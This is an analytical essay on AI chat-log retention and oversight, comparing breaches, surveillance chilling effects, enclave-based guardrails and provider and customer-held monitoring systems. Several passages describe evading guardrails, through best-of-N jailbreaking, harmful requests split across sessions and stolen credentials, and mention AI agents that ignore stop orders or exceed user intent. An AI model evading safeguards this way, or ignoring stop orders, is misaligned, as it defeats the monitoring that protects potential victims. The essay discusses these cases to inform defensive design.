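Christakis (2026), in Part 2 of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, identifies four ways in which a stored conversation leaves the user's control: the provider refers it to the police, the state compels disclosure, an opponent in a lawsuit obtains it, or a breach exposes it. The New York Times orders are the obvious example of disclosure to an opponent in a lawsuit. Breaches happen without a court order and have been frequent. *Artificial Insecurity*, by the international digital rights group Access Now, describes several, and two more came to light in autumn 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) and The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

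| Where | What got out | How | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company (January 2025) | Chat histories, secret keys, technical details | A database that anyone on the internet could open | Access Now |
| OpenAI (late 2025) | Names, email addresses, locations and browser details | An attack through an outside analytics company | Access Now |
| Urban VPN's browser extensions (late 2025) | AI prompts and answers from eight million people | The extensions, some sold as "AI protection", collected them for data brokers | Access Now |
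| 302.ai, an AI platform (October 2026) | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs | An open storage bucket; nobody has confirmed malicious access | Tech Times UK |
| Three companies that run AI models for others (July to November 2026) | Customers' prompts as they arrived | Attackers inside the companies' systems | The Hacker News |

Two of these exposures were storage left open, which takes no skill to exploit. The material was mostly chats, files and account details, and reports of the exposures do not mention a log of guardrail triggers. A trigger log would contain much less data, but each line would be more damaging, since a blackmailer could use its category column to find the shameful entries.

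The last row of the table comes from a study by the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a web link and a set of fake login keys for Amazon's cloud that appeared in no other prompt, so anyone who used them must have read that prompt. Thieves used keys that the researchers had sent to three companies, none of which knew of the breach until the researchers told them. In the largest breach, the thief had copied every prompt the researchers sent during a few short windows in late October. The company had rejected some of those prompts before any model ran, but rejecting them had not kept them private.

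Some of the stolen prompts carried a zero data retention flag. HD Moore, who led the research, said, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." An attacker who copies traffic as it arrives doesn't need the company to store anything.

The research also found that some companies seem to have broken their promises. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the secret links in more than half of the bait prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many such companies, removed three of them and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (points of access to a particular model).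 By 1 December it had not named the three, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

These findings support the second premise, but they are a problem for anyone who would rely on a deletion clause in a contract. A customer cannot tell whether a provider has actually deleted its prompts, so many people who hold this position now trust hardware more than contracts.

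Reuse by the company itself is harder to document than theft. The first part of Christakis's study, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), found that five leading chatbot providers all make some promise not to sell user data, but that users can rarely tell which contractors and vendors may see their conversations. Another worry is that detection systems built to find illegal content easily slide into identifying "risky" behaviour, as *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026) argues in discussing European proposals to scan private messages. The paper's example is an imagined care robot that reports on a lonely man's moods, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

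### Whether people stop asking

The best-known evidence for the third premise comes from studies of what people looked up online before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), tracked views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising, but they fell by nearly 30% immediately after the leaks and then continued to decline. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the leaks. Searches fell for the terms that people rated as more likely to get a searcher into trouble with the US government.

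Both studies measured what people actually did, which is a strength. But totals don't show who stopped reading, or whether those people went without the information or found it elsewhere, and public interest in terrorism also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to surveillance. The surveillance was also by an intelligence agency and was front-page news, a much stronger shock than a paragraph in a chatbot's privacy policy.

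Experiments can better isolate the effect of surveillance on what people say. Karpa (2025) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan after showing some a reminder of government surveillance, others an assurance of privacy, and the rest neither. The reminder reduced responses to sensitive questions by about three percentage points. Festic, Buchi and colleagues ran a field experiment on a representative sample and also found that people censor themselves under "dataveillance", the routine monitoring of their digital traces. They found no sign that the effect differed between social groups.

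Karpa also found that the assurance of privacy had no effect, which weakens the privacy advocates' case. Kazakhs may have good reason to distrust such assurances. Still, if people don't believe a promise of privacy, they may be little more candid with a company that stops storing their prompts.

Studies of chatbot users are newer and mostly small. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), a study of people who share an AI account, participants described avoiding topics or toning down prompts because the other users might read them. Some were more self-conscious with friends and siblings than with strangers who had split the cost of an account. A reviewer at OpenAI is more like a stranger, so the effect of provider monitoring could be milder than that of sharing an account with a friend or sibling.

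The evidence on people with suicidal thoughts concerns human helpers. Young adults in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* said they hid such thoughts from professionals because they feared being reported or hospitalised against their will. One student held back from a university counsellor because "I don't know what she'll do if I tell her". In *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, a volunteer guessed that about 75% of high-risk texters break off when asked for a surname or address, but warned the researchers not to treat the figure as data. People in danger evidently consider what a listener might do with their name, though a provider that never learns it can't send an ambulance. Whether they have the same concern with a chatbot is a separate question.

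Some evidence counts against this case. The chatbot users with mental health disorders who took part in *A Conditional Companion* (2026) hardly brought up privacy. Among the 21 people interviewed for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), those who saw a privacy risk in using chatbots for mental health support tended to think the benefits outweighed it. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive, but that their behaviour did not match their concern.

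These users may not much mind, or they may not know. DuckDuckGo found that most people are unaware that most AI services train on their conversations by default. If users don't know, they are asking freely only because they misunderstand the arrangement, and they will start holding back when they learn about it, for example from news of a police referral. That is plausible, but none of these studies tests it. A better test would be to tell a random half of a chatbot's users that staff may read flagged chats, then compare what the two halves ask over the next month.

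Canada's proposed Bill C-34 would require chatbot services to interrupt conversations in which a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or to kill or seriously hurt somebody, with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. In an Epoch Times article on the bill, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal group, argues that a service can find those conversations only by scrutinising a vast number of lawful ones. He expects companies to protect themselves by over-reporting to the police, and users to avoid discussing history, extremism and mental health. He is right that services would have to scrutinise lawful conversations, but software can do this without anyone reading or keeping the chats.

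### A guardrail that staff cannot look into

That possibility is the fourth premise, and since May 2026 it has had a mass-market example. Meta's Incognito Chat, announced on 13 May for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, runs the model and its guardrails inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a part of a server that the hardware seals off from the machine's own operating system and its administrators. The general approach is called confidential computing. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, describe the design. If r.lindqvist typed the insulin question there, it would work like this:

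1. Before sending anything, the phone asks for proof of what the server is running. The server's hardware returns a signed statement with a fingerprint of the software in the enclave, a step called remote attestation. The phone checks the fingerprint against the version that Meta has publicly logged, and refuses to send the question if they differ.
2. The phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that it shares only with the enclave, and sends it through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay can see who is asking but not what. Meta's gateway receives a scrambled message without the user's identity.
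3. The enclave decrypts the question. Safety classifiers score it, and the model has its own training to refuse such requests. Meta chose the threshold in advance, but doesn't learn that this question crossed it.
4. The enclave encrypts the refusal, sends it back and wipes the question from its memory.

When the guardrail triggers, no record of it exists outside the enclave, so Meta cannot give one to the police or a newspaper's lawyers, or lose one to a thief. The user can still choose to report a conversation, which sends that exchange to Meta in readable form.

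Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program does what its operator claims. Independent reviewers have done some of this checking. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them severe, including a way for the software that manages the server to read the enclave's protected memory. Meta fixed all eight before launch. Another firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days reviewing an earlier WhatsApp feature built on the same system and confirmed that the feature kept no data. It also noted that the user's anonymity depends on Meta and the relay company not colluding.

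Users must also trust the chip makers, AMD and Nvidia. Barczentewicz notes that neither the graphics chips' memory nor the links between the chips are encrypted, that AMD does not guarantee protection against certain attacks, and that Meta had yet to give outside researchers all the access it promised. Academic researchers have repeatedly found ways into enclaves. Barczentewicz accepts these risks because exploiting them takes a sophisticated attack, whereas an ordinary chat log can be subpoenaed or read by an employee with the right password. The comparison seems fair. The thief in the Dragos study who copied requests as they arrived would probably have collected only scrambled text from such a system.

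Apple announced a design similar to Meta's, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Access Now praises Maple and Confer, two open-source assistants that protect chats from end to end. Confer's maker, Moxie Marlinspike, co-wrote the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal. Access Now is much warier of OpenAI's plan to encrypt ChatGPT messages while "fully automated systems" look for safety issues. It suspects that this means scanning messages on the user's device, which it thinks weakens encryption and makes it easier to add new uses later.

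This protection makes the assistant less useful to the user. Incognito Chat launched without images, and it remembers nothing from one session to the next, so someone managing a long illness has to explain the illness again each time. Meta also gives up using the chats for training or to target advertisements.

### Misuse spread over many requests

The main objection is that a provider that keeps no records can only judge one conversation at a time. A poisoner might ask about insulin doses on Monday, about what a post-mortem detects on Wednesday, and about Daniel Reyes's work schedule the week after, each time in a new session. None of these questions would necessarily trigger a guardrail on its own, and connecting them requires stored records, which an enclave that wipes its memory doesn't have. The user could also try fifty wordings of a blocked question until one got through. Christakis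 and Swire note that Meta AI can temporarily block people who keep trying to get round its safeguards, and that the enclave can do this on its own. Presumably that works best within a session, since the system is designed to delete what came before.

The provider's engineers also cannot see which innocent questions the guardrail refuses or which dangerous ones it lets through. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems of such designs. If the enclave wrongly cuts off a nurse, for example, the nurse has no record to support an appeal.

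Another objection is that being unable to read chats can serve the provider's interests as well as the user's. Lawsuits against chatbot companies often depend on what the company knew or should have known about a dangerous user. Christakis and Swire observe that a company that cannot read its chats can be held responsible for much less, and would presumably refer fewer people to the police. They suggest holding companies accountable instead for their design, meaning the thresholds and refusals they build in before launch.

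Defenders of minimal retention concede much of the main objection but reply that stored records catch fewer people than it assumes, because skilled misusers evade classifiers whether or not anyone keeps the results. Christakis and Swire add that the police have other sources, such as location data, phone metadata and cloud backups, and that the burden of keeping chats readable would fall on the vast majority of users, who are of no interest to any investigator. The argument about other sources is stronger for solving crimes than for preventing them. Location data helps once the police have a suspect, but if r.lindqvist has never come to anyone's attention, the questions about insulin may be the only warning.

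Barczentewicz considers it a worse design to let the enclave retain information and send out an alert only when a pattern looks serious. The alert would have to include some of the conversation for a human reviewer, and that copy would be as exposed to subpoenas and theft as any other log. Users also couldn't know in advance which words would trigger an alert, because the classifier's results change with phrasing and with each update. Someone asking about a medication interaction might be flagged along with someone planning a poisoning. An alert limited to a category and a severity would expose less, but a reviewer couldn't use it to tell the two apart.

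## The case for the AI provider keeping and reviewing the records

Most large AI providers keep prompts and answers, at least for a while, and let some staff read them. Defenders of this practice argue that the provider can notice things nobody else can, and that a company selling access to a powerful model ought to find out what people do with it.

### What the companies keep

The most exact figures come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, for consumers, and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, for businesses. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) are clear about ordinary chats and vaguer about flagged ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives no number of days for any data in either its consumer privacy policy (DeepSeek (2026)) or its developer terms (DeepSeek (2025)). In the table, "unstated" means the company's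 page on the subject gives no period.

| Provider and users | Ordinary chats | Deleted chats | Flagged chats | Classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | Until the user deletes them; temporary chats up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons | Unstated | Unstated |
| OpenAI, businesses using the API | Up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs | Varies by feature | Up to 30 days, or longer if needed to prevent harm | Same as flagged chats |
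| Anthropic, consumers | No fixed limit | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, businesses | 30 days through the API; no fixed limit in products that save chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years |
| Google, consumers | 18 months by default; temporary chats 72 hours | Unstated; up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them; otherwise unstated | Unstated |
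| Google, businesses | Up to 30 days for certain advanced models; otherwise unstated | Unstated | Up to 90 days | Unstated |
| Microsoft, consumers | 18 months by default | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Microsoft, businesses using Azure | Until the customer deletes them, in features that store chats | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| DeepSeek, consumers | As long as the account exists | Unstated | "As necessary" to deal with the violation | Unstated |
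| DeepSeek, developers | Unstated | Unstated | Kept if DeepSeek suspects illegal use; period unstated | Unstated |

A provider that states no retention period may still keep records for a long time. An answer on Microsoft's support forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025), gave 30 days as the maximum retention period for Azure OpenAI prompts, but the company's current page on the subject has no figure. Anthropic is the only one of the five providers that states a separate retention period for scores, so its seven years look bad beside competitors that may keep scores just as long.

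A provider may keep a chat after the user deletes it. If r.lindqvist had typed the insulin question into a personal Claude account on 17 November 2026 and deleted the chat that evening, Anthropic would normally erase it by 17 December. If Anthropic's systems had flagged the chat as a violation, the company could keep the text until November 2028 and the score until November 2033. Google keeps its copy of a chat that a reviewer has already read, even if the user deletes the chat.

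### What only the provider can see

Suppose the poisoner asks about insulin doses on the Swedish company's app, about post-mortems on a legal research app, and about Daniel Reyes's shifts from a personal account. Each app company sees one question and has little reason to worry. If all three services use the same provider, it could see all the questions and might connect them. The coded identifiers that OpenAI asks for would help if both app companies hashed the same email address in the same way, but the codes would not match if one company hashed a username instead.

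The provider sees less than this argument usually assumes, because some people use its models through cloud companies that limit its access to the data. Microsoft tells Azure customers that their prompts are not available to OpenAI, so if a person used both ChatGPT and an Azure-based app, each company would hold only part of the evidence. Anthropic says that when Claude is used through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, retained data stays in the cloud company's environment. Google says customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models, must agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

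Stolen logins are a stronger argument for having the provider keep and review the records. In September 2026 Anthropic said that some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that this was hard to detect without monitoring traffic (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). A bank may have good reason to trust its own staff, but a thief using the bank's credentials looks like the bank to the provider. The bank could find the thief in its own logs if somebody checked them. The provider can also compare the traffic with what the same thief is doing through other customers' accounts.

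Stored text also lets engineers correct the guardrail. When Fable 5 receives certain questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a guardrail can send them to a weaker model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's figures, this happens in under 5% of sessions. It also reports that the company tuned the guardrail conservatively, knowing it would sometimes catch harmless requests. Engineers can find those false alarms in flagged chats, but to find dangerous requests that the guardrail missed, they also need a sample of unflagged chats. OpenAI may store such a sample, along with flagged content, under an arrangement in which automated systems do the reviewing.

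Records also help establish who is responsible for what happened. If Daniel Reyes died, investigators would ask whether the guardrail fired, who saw the flag and what they did about it. The provider's records could show that it failed to act, but without them it could only describe how its system was supposed to work. Keeping records is therefore a risk for the company too, which makes it somewhat easier to believe that its motive is safety. The appeal of this accountability depends on who is asking for the records. DeepSeek, for example, promises to keep records of suspected illegal behaviour and report them to the competent authorities, under a contract governed by the law of mainland China.

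Microsoft's practice suggests that a provider can manage without stored text. According to an older version of its documentation, Microsoft opted its office assistant, Copilot for Microsoft 365, out of human abuse review and instead checked for abuse in real time, with no standing access to customers' data. Some Azure customers can get similar terms, under which Microsoft stores none of their prompts for review but software still checks each exchange as it happens. If the software finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask them to accept human review.

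This approach stores messages only once there is a suspicion. It probably works better with staff, whom an employer knows and can discipline, than with an anonymous public. By the time Microsoft asks to read the messages, the earlier ones are gone and the customer knows somebody is looking.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In June 2026 Anthropic rejected that approach for its most capable models. In April it had given Mythos Preview, which it thought too dangerous to release publicly, to about 50 partner organisations. On 9 June it launched two versions of a successor, Claude Fable 5 for anyone to use and Claude Mythos 5, with some guardrails lifted, for vetted users. Anthropic announced that it would keep every prompt and answer for 30 days, both on its own services and on other companies' clouds. Forrester warned clients that the rule overrode zero data retention agreements they had already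 negotiated, and that "there is no opt-out".

The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored, or for users of its other models. A customer with zero data retention could turn on storage in one workspace, a separate area of its account, and use the new models there without changing its other workspaces. Requests to the new models from a workspace without storage failed with an error message.

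Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule on the grounds that some misuse is spread over many requests. Its examples are state espionage, data extortion campaigns, and "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt.

These examples support storing more than one request at a time, but they do not all support keeping records for 30 days. Someone using a program to try hundreds of wordings could finish in an afternoon, and records kept for a day or two would probably be enough to catch them. The risk of a patient spy is a better reason to keep records for a month, and perhaps longer. Anthropic does not explain on its help page why it chose 30 days. Forrester pointed out that the figure lines up with a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release, and suggested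 that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had moved closer together. The connection seems weak, since the order covers models and not customers' prompts.

The rule also changed less for flagged chats than the reaction to it might suggest. The terms in force just before June already allowed Anthropic to keep a flagged session for up to two years, even for a customer with zero data retention. The new rule added unflagged sessions. If the insulin question triggered a guardrail, Anthropic might have kept it under either set of terms. Under the earlier terms, it would not have kept the innocent-looking questions about post-mortems and work shifts.

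By default, no one at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can get access, and only through a controlled route, for example when automated systems have flagged the content. A tamper-proof log records every access, and reviewers cannot suppress entries. Eligible organisations can add encryption keys that they manage themselves. According to Forrester, Anthropic also promised to use the data only for safety and not to train new Claude models.

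Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's current statement of the policy, describes the exception as data "subject to a safety investigation". It also describes 30 days as a minimum, while the companion page gives 30 days as the retention period, and it is unclear which wording applies.

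Regulated firms objected strongly. Willing reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use among its own staff. Anthropic discussed the problem with more than 100 business customers, many of whom accepted the safety argument but still found the rule difficult to work with. The GDPR allows storage that a company can justify, so Willing goes too far in calling such storage a violation. Still, a law firm would have to justify each extra copy to its clients, whose secrets could leak from it.

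Competition added to the pressure. On 19 August OpenAI announced that it expected to use Private Safety Processing to serve its most advanced models safely without retaining business customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's rule. Less than two weeks later Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would keep the monitoring data in the customer's cloud. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

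News coverage treated this as the end of the rule, but the rule is still in force. As Anthropic now states it:

- The 30-day minimum applies by default to six models, namely versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos, wherever a customer uses them.
- Zero data retention is unavailable in any workspace or cloud subscription from which someone can reach these models.
- Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption for the three Fable models, for their own internal business applications. The exemption is meant to last until they move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026.
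- Some products built on Claude may offer the exemption to their own eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic.
- Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption, and its real-time classifiers still check all traffic.

The company behind r.lindqvist's app would probably not qualify for the exemption, because it sells the assistant to outsiders. A bank using Fable for its own analysts might. Exempting organisations that know who their users are makes some sense as a safety policy, but it leaves members of the public with less privacy than bank employees.

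Thirty-day storage has also spread beyond Anthropic's own services. Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days when its cloud customers use Fable, Mythos or several of OpenAI's GPT models, unless the model's provider approves an exemption. It may also keep logs for 30 days, inside the customer's environment, for one version of its own Gemini 4 Argon with looser cybersecurity limits. Google says this meets zero-retention standards for customers with a negotiated master agreement because its staff have no right to read the logs, though customers may not expect "zero retention" to include a month of storage.

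### Who checks the reviewers

Companies restrict their reviewers in different ways. Microsoft employees who review Azure prompts need a team manager's approval for access, and they look up requests by number from specially secured computers. They can see only prompts that the monitoring system has flagged or that are part of a suspicious pattern. Employees in the European Economic Area handle data from services deployed there. Google uses its own staff and outside contractors to review Gemini chats, and disconnects the chats from the user's account before contractors receive them. Users of Microsoft's consumer Copilot cannot opt out of human review. Microsoft also has outside research organisations examine some conversation logs, for example to study how people look for extremist material.

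Most of these controls are internal. A manager who approves a request works for the same company as the reviewer and may face the same pressure to clear the queue. Anthropic's tamper-proof log is a better safeguard because a reviewer who looked up a former partner's chats could not remove the entry. Somebody still has to read the log and ask why the entry is there, and Anthropic's description of the rule does not name an outside auditor.

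Some business customers can do part of the monitoring of the provider's access to their records themselves. Anthropic offers eligible organisations "access transparency audit logs", and Google extends a similar service to the prompts it logs for abuse monitoring. With such a log, the app company could see that someone at the provider had opened a conversation and demand an explanation. However, Google does not let customers encrypt these prompt logs with their own keys, so they cannot use encryption to prevent that access.

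Consumers get neither option. An outside auditor could take a random sample of accesses each quarter, check whether each was justified by a flag or a case, and publish the number that were not. The auditor would rarely need to read the chats. The audits would cost little compared with running the review teams, and would give users stronger evidence than the company's own account of its conduct.

The person under review needs some protection as well. Under a 2025 version of Microsoft's Azure documentation, customers get a chance to explain or fix the problem before they lose access, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. This protects the app company but not necessarily r.lindqvist, whose explanation (perhaps that the prompt was for a novel) would have to go through the app company's support desk.

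### Seven years for a score

Anthropic doesn't explain on its retention pages why it keeps classification scores so much longer than the chats they describe. Its older document *Data input controls and audit* applied the seven years to scores "for all products", without limiting it to flagged chats. The current wording covers only chats that its automated systems flag as violations, so the practice seems to have narrowed.

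A provider might keep records to recognise banned users who come back. If Anthropic bans a poisoner in 2026, it will want to know if the same person opens an account in 2030. For that it needs an identifier and a record of the ban, but not the classifier's score. A provider might also keep records to measure how classifiers perform over the years. This requires scores but no names, though scores from different classifier versions are hard to compare.

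Lawsuits are a more plausible reason to keep the score, since a victim's family might sue long after the event and ask what the company knew. But the score could be poor evidence by then, because Anthropic may delete the text after two years and keep the score for another five, with nothing left for either side to check it against.

The best argument for keeping scores longer than transcripts is that a leaked score does less damage. But a score is still a judgement about a person, and an automated flag is enough to start the retention period. Anthropic mentions no shorter period for flags that a reviewer later dismisses, so a false positive on a nurse's prompt might be kept as long as the record of a real threat. Under the GDPR's necessity test, Anthropic would need to give a European regulator better reasons than it has given its users. Seven years would be easier to defend if Anthropic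 kept only the scores for confirmed violations that long and deleted all others along with the text.

### Training classifiers on flagged chats

Consumers can tell Anthropic not to train its models on their chats, but Anthropic still uses flagged conversations for "model improvement", according to a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies. The permitted purposes are detecting harmful content, enforcing Anthropic's policies and advancing AI safety research. Under an apparently older version of the policy, Anthropic separated flagged content from the user's ID and used it to train both its safety classifiers and "internal generative models", but reserved the right to re-identify the user to enforce its rules. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic still has this right.

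There is a good argument for training the classifiers on flagged chats. The nurse's blocked question is the kind of example that could teach a classifier not to block nurses, and this would mostly benefit other innocent users. If everyone could withhold their flagged chats, misusers would presumably do so first, and the classifier would learn from an unrepresentative sample.

The argument is weaker for generative models. A model that writes text might repeat Daniel Reyes's name to a stranger if engineers left it in the training data, while a classifier is unlikely to because it outputs a category or a number. "AI safety research" is also a much wider purpose than fixing a filter. And if the company flags a person's chat by mistake, that person loses the benefit of opting out.

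The position for businesses is different, though not entirely clear. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. Yet according to Forrester, one stated purpose of the 30-day rule is to reduce false positives in the guardrails. Engineers can reduce some of them by adjusting thresholds, but the obvious method is to retrain the classifiers, which are also models. Google is more definite. It says it will not use the prompts it logs from cloud customers to train or fine-tune "any AI/ML models", which on a plain reading includes classifiers.

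Google can perhaps make that promise because it has another source of data. Its notice for Gemini consumers lists updating safety classifiers among the reasons for processing their chats. If other providers separated business and consumer data in the same way, they would train guardrails for banks and hospitals mainly on what the public types at home, and those guardrails might keep misclassifying the questions that bankers and nurses ask at work.

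## The case for leaving the records with the business customer

If a bank or a hospital kept the records itself, people who understand banking or nursing could review the flagged questions. Zero data retention (ZDR) contracts already leave customers with the only copy, but they keep the provider from spotting misuse spread over several exchanges. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a system to detect such misuse. In both, the customer controls the text, software searches it for patterns, and nobody who works for the provider needs to read it.

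### Why regulated firms want their own reviewers

According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic discussed its safeguard design with customers including every American bank that regulators rank as important to the global financial system. Anthropic still sees value in having a person review flags to confirm real misuse and clear false positives, but many customers wanted that person to be their own employee. Rules restrict who may read privileged legal papers, non-public information and reports on drug safety, and these firms already employ people with the training and clearance to do it.

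Law firms probably have the most to lose if someone outside the firm can read their prompts. When Judge Rakoff refused to treat Bradley Heppner's chats with Claude as privileged, he relied partly on a privacy policy that let Anthropic disclose them. A law firm can answer that argument better if nobody at the provider can open the text. The comparison is loose, though, because Heppner was using Claude without a lawyer's instructions.

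Banks have a more bureaucratic reason to keep the records themselves. A bank that lets a new company store its data has to notify its customers, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. It can avoid much of this by keeping the logs in a cloud account it already uses. In a statement that Anthropic published, Wells Fargo describes the arrangement this way: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

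For hospitals, the main argument is that they can resolve a flag much better than Anthropic can. The law matters less here because Anthropic already offers organisations covered by HIPAA, the American health privacy law, a separate arrangement that protects stored patient data without requiring immediate deletion. Suppose a nurse types the insulin question about Daniel Reyes. A reviewer at Anthropic sees a possible poisoning. A reviewer at the hospital can look up that Reyes is a patient, that somebody gave him the wrong dose at 22:30, and that the nurse called a doctor two minutes later. The evidence that clears the nurse is in the hospital's files, so the hospital's reviewer doesn't need to read the rest of the nurse's chats.

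### The two systems

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that EFS had entered public beta, a test version open to outside customers.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
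|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | On systems that the customer controls; OpenAI is also developing storage on its own systems | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the encryption keys | The customer; OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys to text on its systems | The customer, if it chooses that option |
| What the monitor reads | Related exchanges, taken together | A rolling window of traffic |
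| What it looks for | Repeated probing of safeguards, coordination across accounts, threats disguised as research, AI agents that ignore an order to stop | Work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, stolen or leaked credentials, AI agents that exceed what the user intended |
| What the provider receives | The alert's category and severity | Unclear from the announcement |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A "Safety Case" without prompts or responses |
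| Who does human review | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What happens on appeal | The customer can choose to send OpenAI relevant information | The announcement describes no procedure |

Monitoring software must decrypt text to look for patterns in it, so it has access to the readable text, as the model did when it answered, even if the customer holds the key. The customer usually keeps the key in a key-management service and lets a particular program use it. The program decrypts the text, analyses it and reports, and the service logs each use of the key. By holding the key, the customer prevents the provider's employees from browsing the archive, and anyone who wants a readable copy, including an opponent in a lawsuit, has to go to the customer.

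Each part of EFS is optional, so a customer could keep the archive in its own account and still let Anthropic's reviewers look at flags. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing the data and moving it in and out. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards instead of Anthropic (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Support for Microsoft's cloud was still to come in late November.

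Pogorelec also reports that the provider is not allowed to use the data to train models or classifiers, so the nurse's false alarm will not improve the guardrail, and the hospital could have to clear the same kind of flag repeatedly.

Early customers, including Microsoft and Databricks, were testing OpenAI's Private Safety Processing in August, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI promised to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By early December it did not appear to have published the paper or announced a wider rollout.

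Both companies have in effect conceded that detection does not require the provider to own the archive. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called its 30-day rule "essential" for catching attacks spread over many requests. EFS still stores the requests, but in the customer's account. If EFS works as Anthropic describes, Anthropic needed the requests to be stored and monitored, but did not need to store them itself.

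### A stolen login, day by day

Stolen logins, which Anthropic gave as a reason for monitoring traffic, are a hard case for both designs. Pogorelec describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, documented in Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Suppose a thief tricks a bank analyst into giving away a login, then uses the bank's AI account to prepare a break-in at another company. The first two questions follow an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters.

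1. *Monday.* The thief asks about a weakness in the target company's software. A guardrail that checks single exchanges treats this as ordinary security research and lets it through. Under either system, the text goes into storage that the bank controls.
2. *Tuesday.* In a new conversation, the thief asks about remote access and which security tools can spot it. This passes too.
3. *Wednesday.* The thief asks for help with a program that would copy files from the target. The monitor analyses the three days together and raises an alert for a likely cyberattack. Anthropic's monitor also looks for signs of stolen credentials, so it might flag the login itself, perhaps because the analyst normally asks about bond prices.
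4. *The alert goes out.* With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives something like "cyberattack, high" and can restrict the account on that basis, while the bank receives the full alert. With EFS, the bank can retrieve a Safety Case from its cloud storage or have its security software fetch it automatically. The Safety Case contains none of the thief's words, so the bank's reviewer has to look them up in the bank's own archive.
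5. *Thursday.* The reviewer phones the analyst, who spent Tuesday on a plane, and cancels the login.

With one phone call, the bank can answer a question that a reviewer at OpenAI or Anthropic could only guess at. The bank would also know if the supposed thief was a tester it had hired. Under EFS, it could then close the case. Under OpenAI's system, if OpenAI had already restricted the account, the bank might have to send proof of the test, and possibly some of the text, to regain access.

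A thief who waited three weeks between questions might fall outside the monitor's rolling window. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic does not say how long that window is. The thief could also use logins from three different banks. Both companies want to catch activity spread across accounts, but it is unclear whether their software can compare different customers' archives when each customer holds its own keys.

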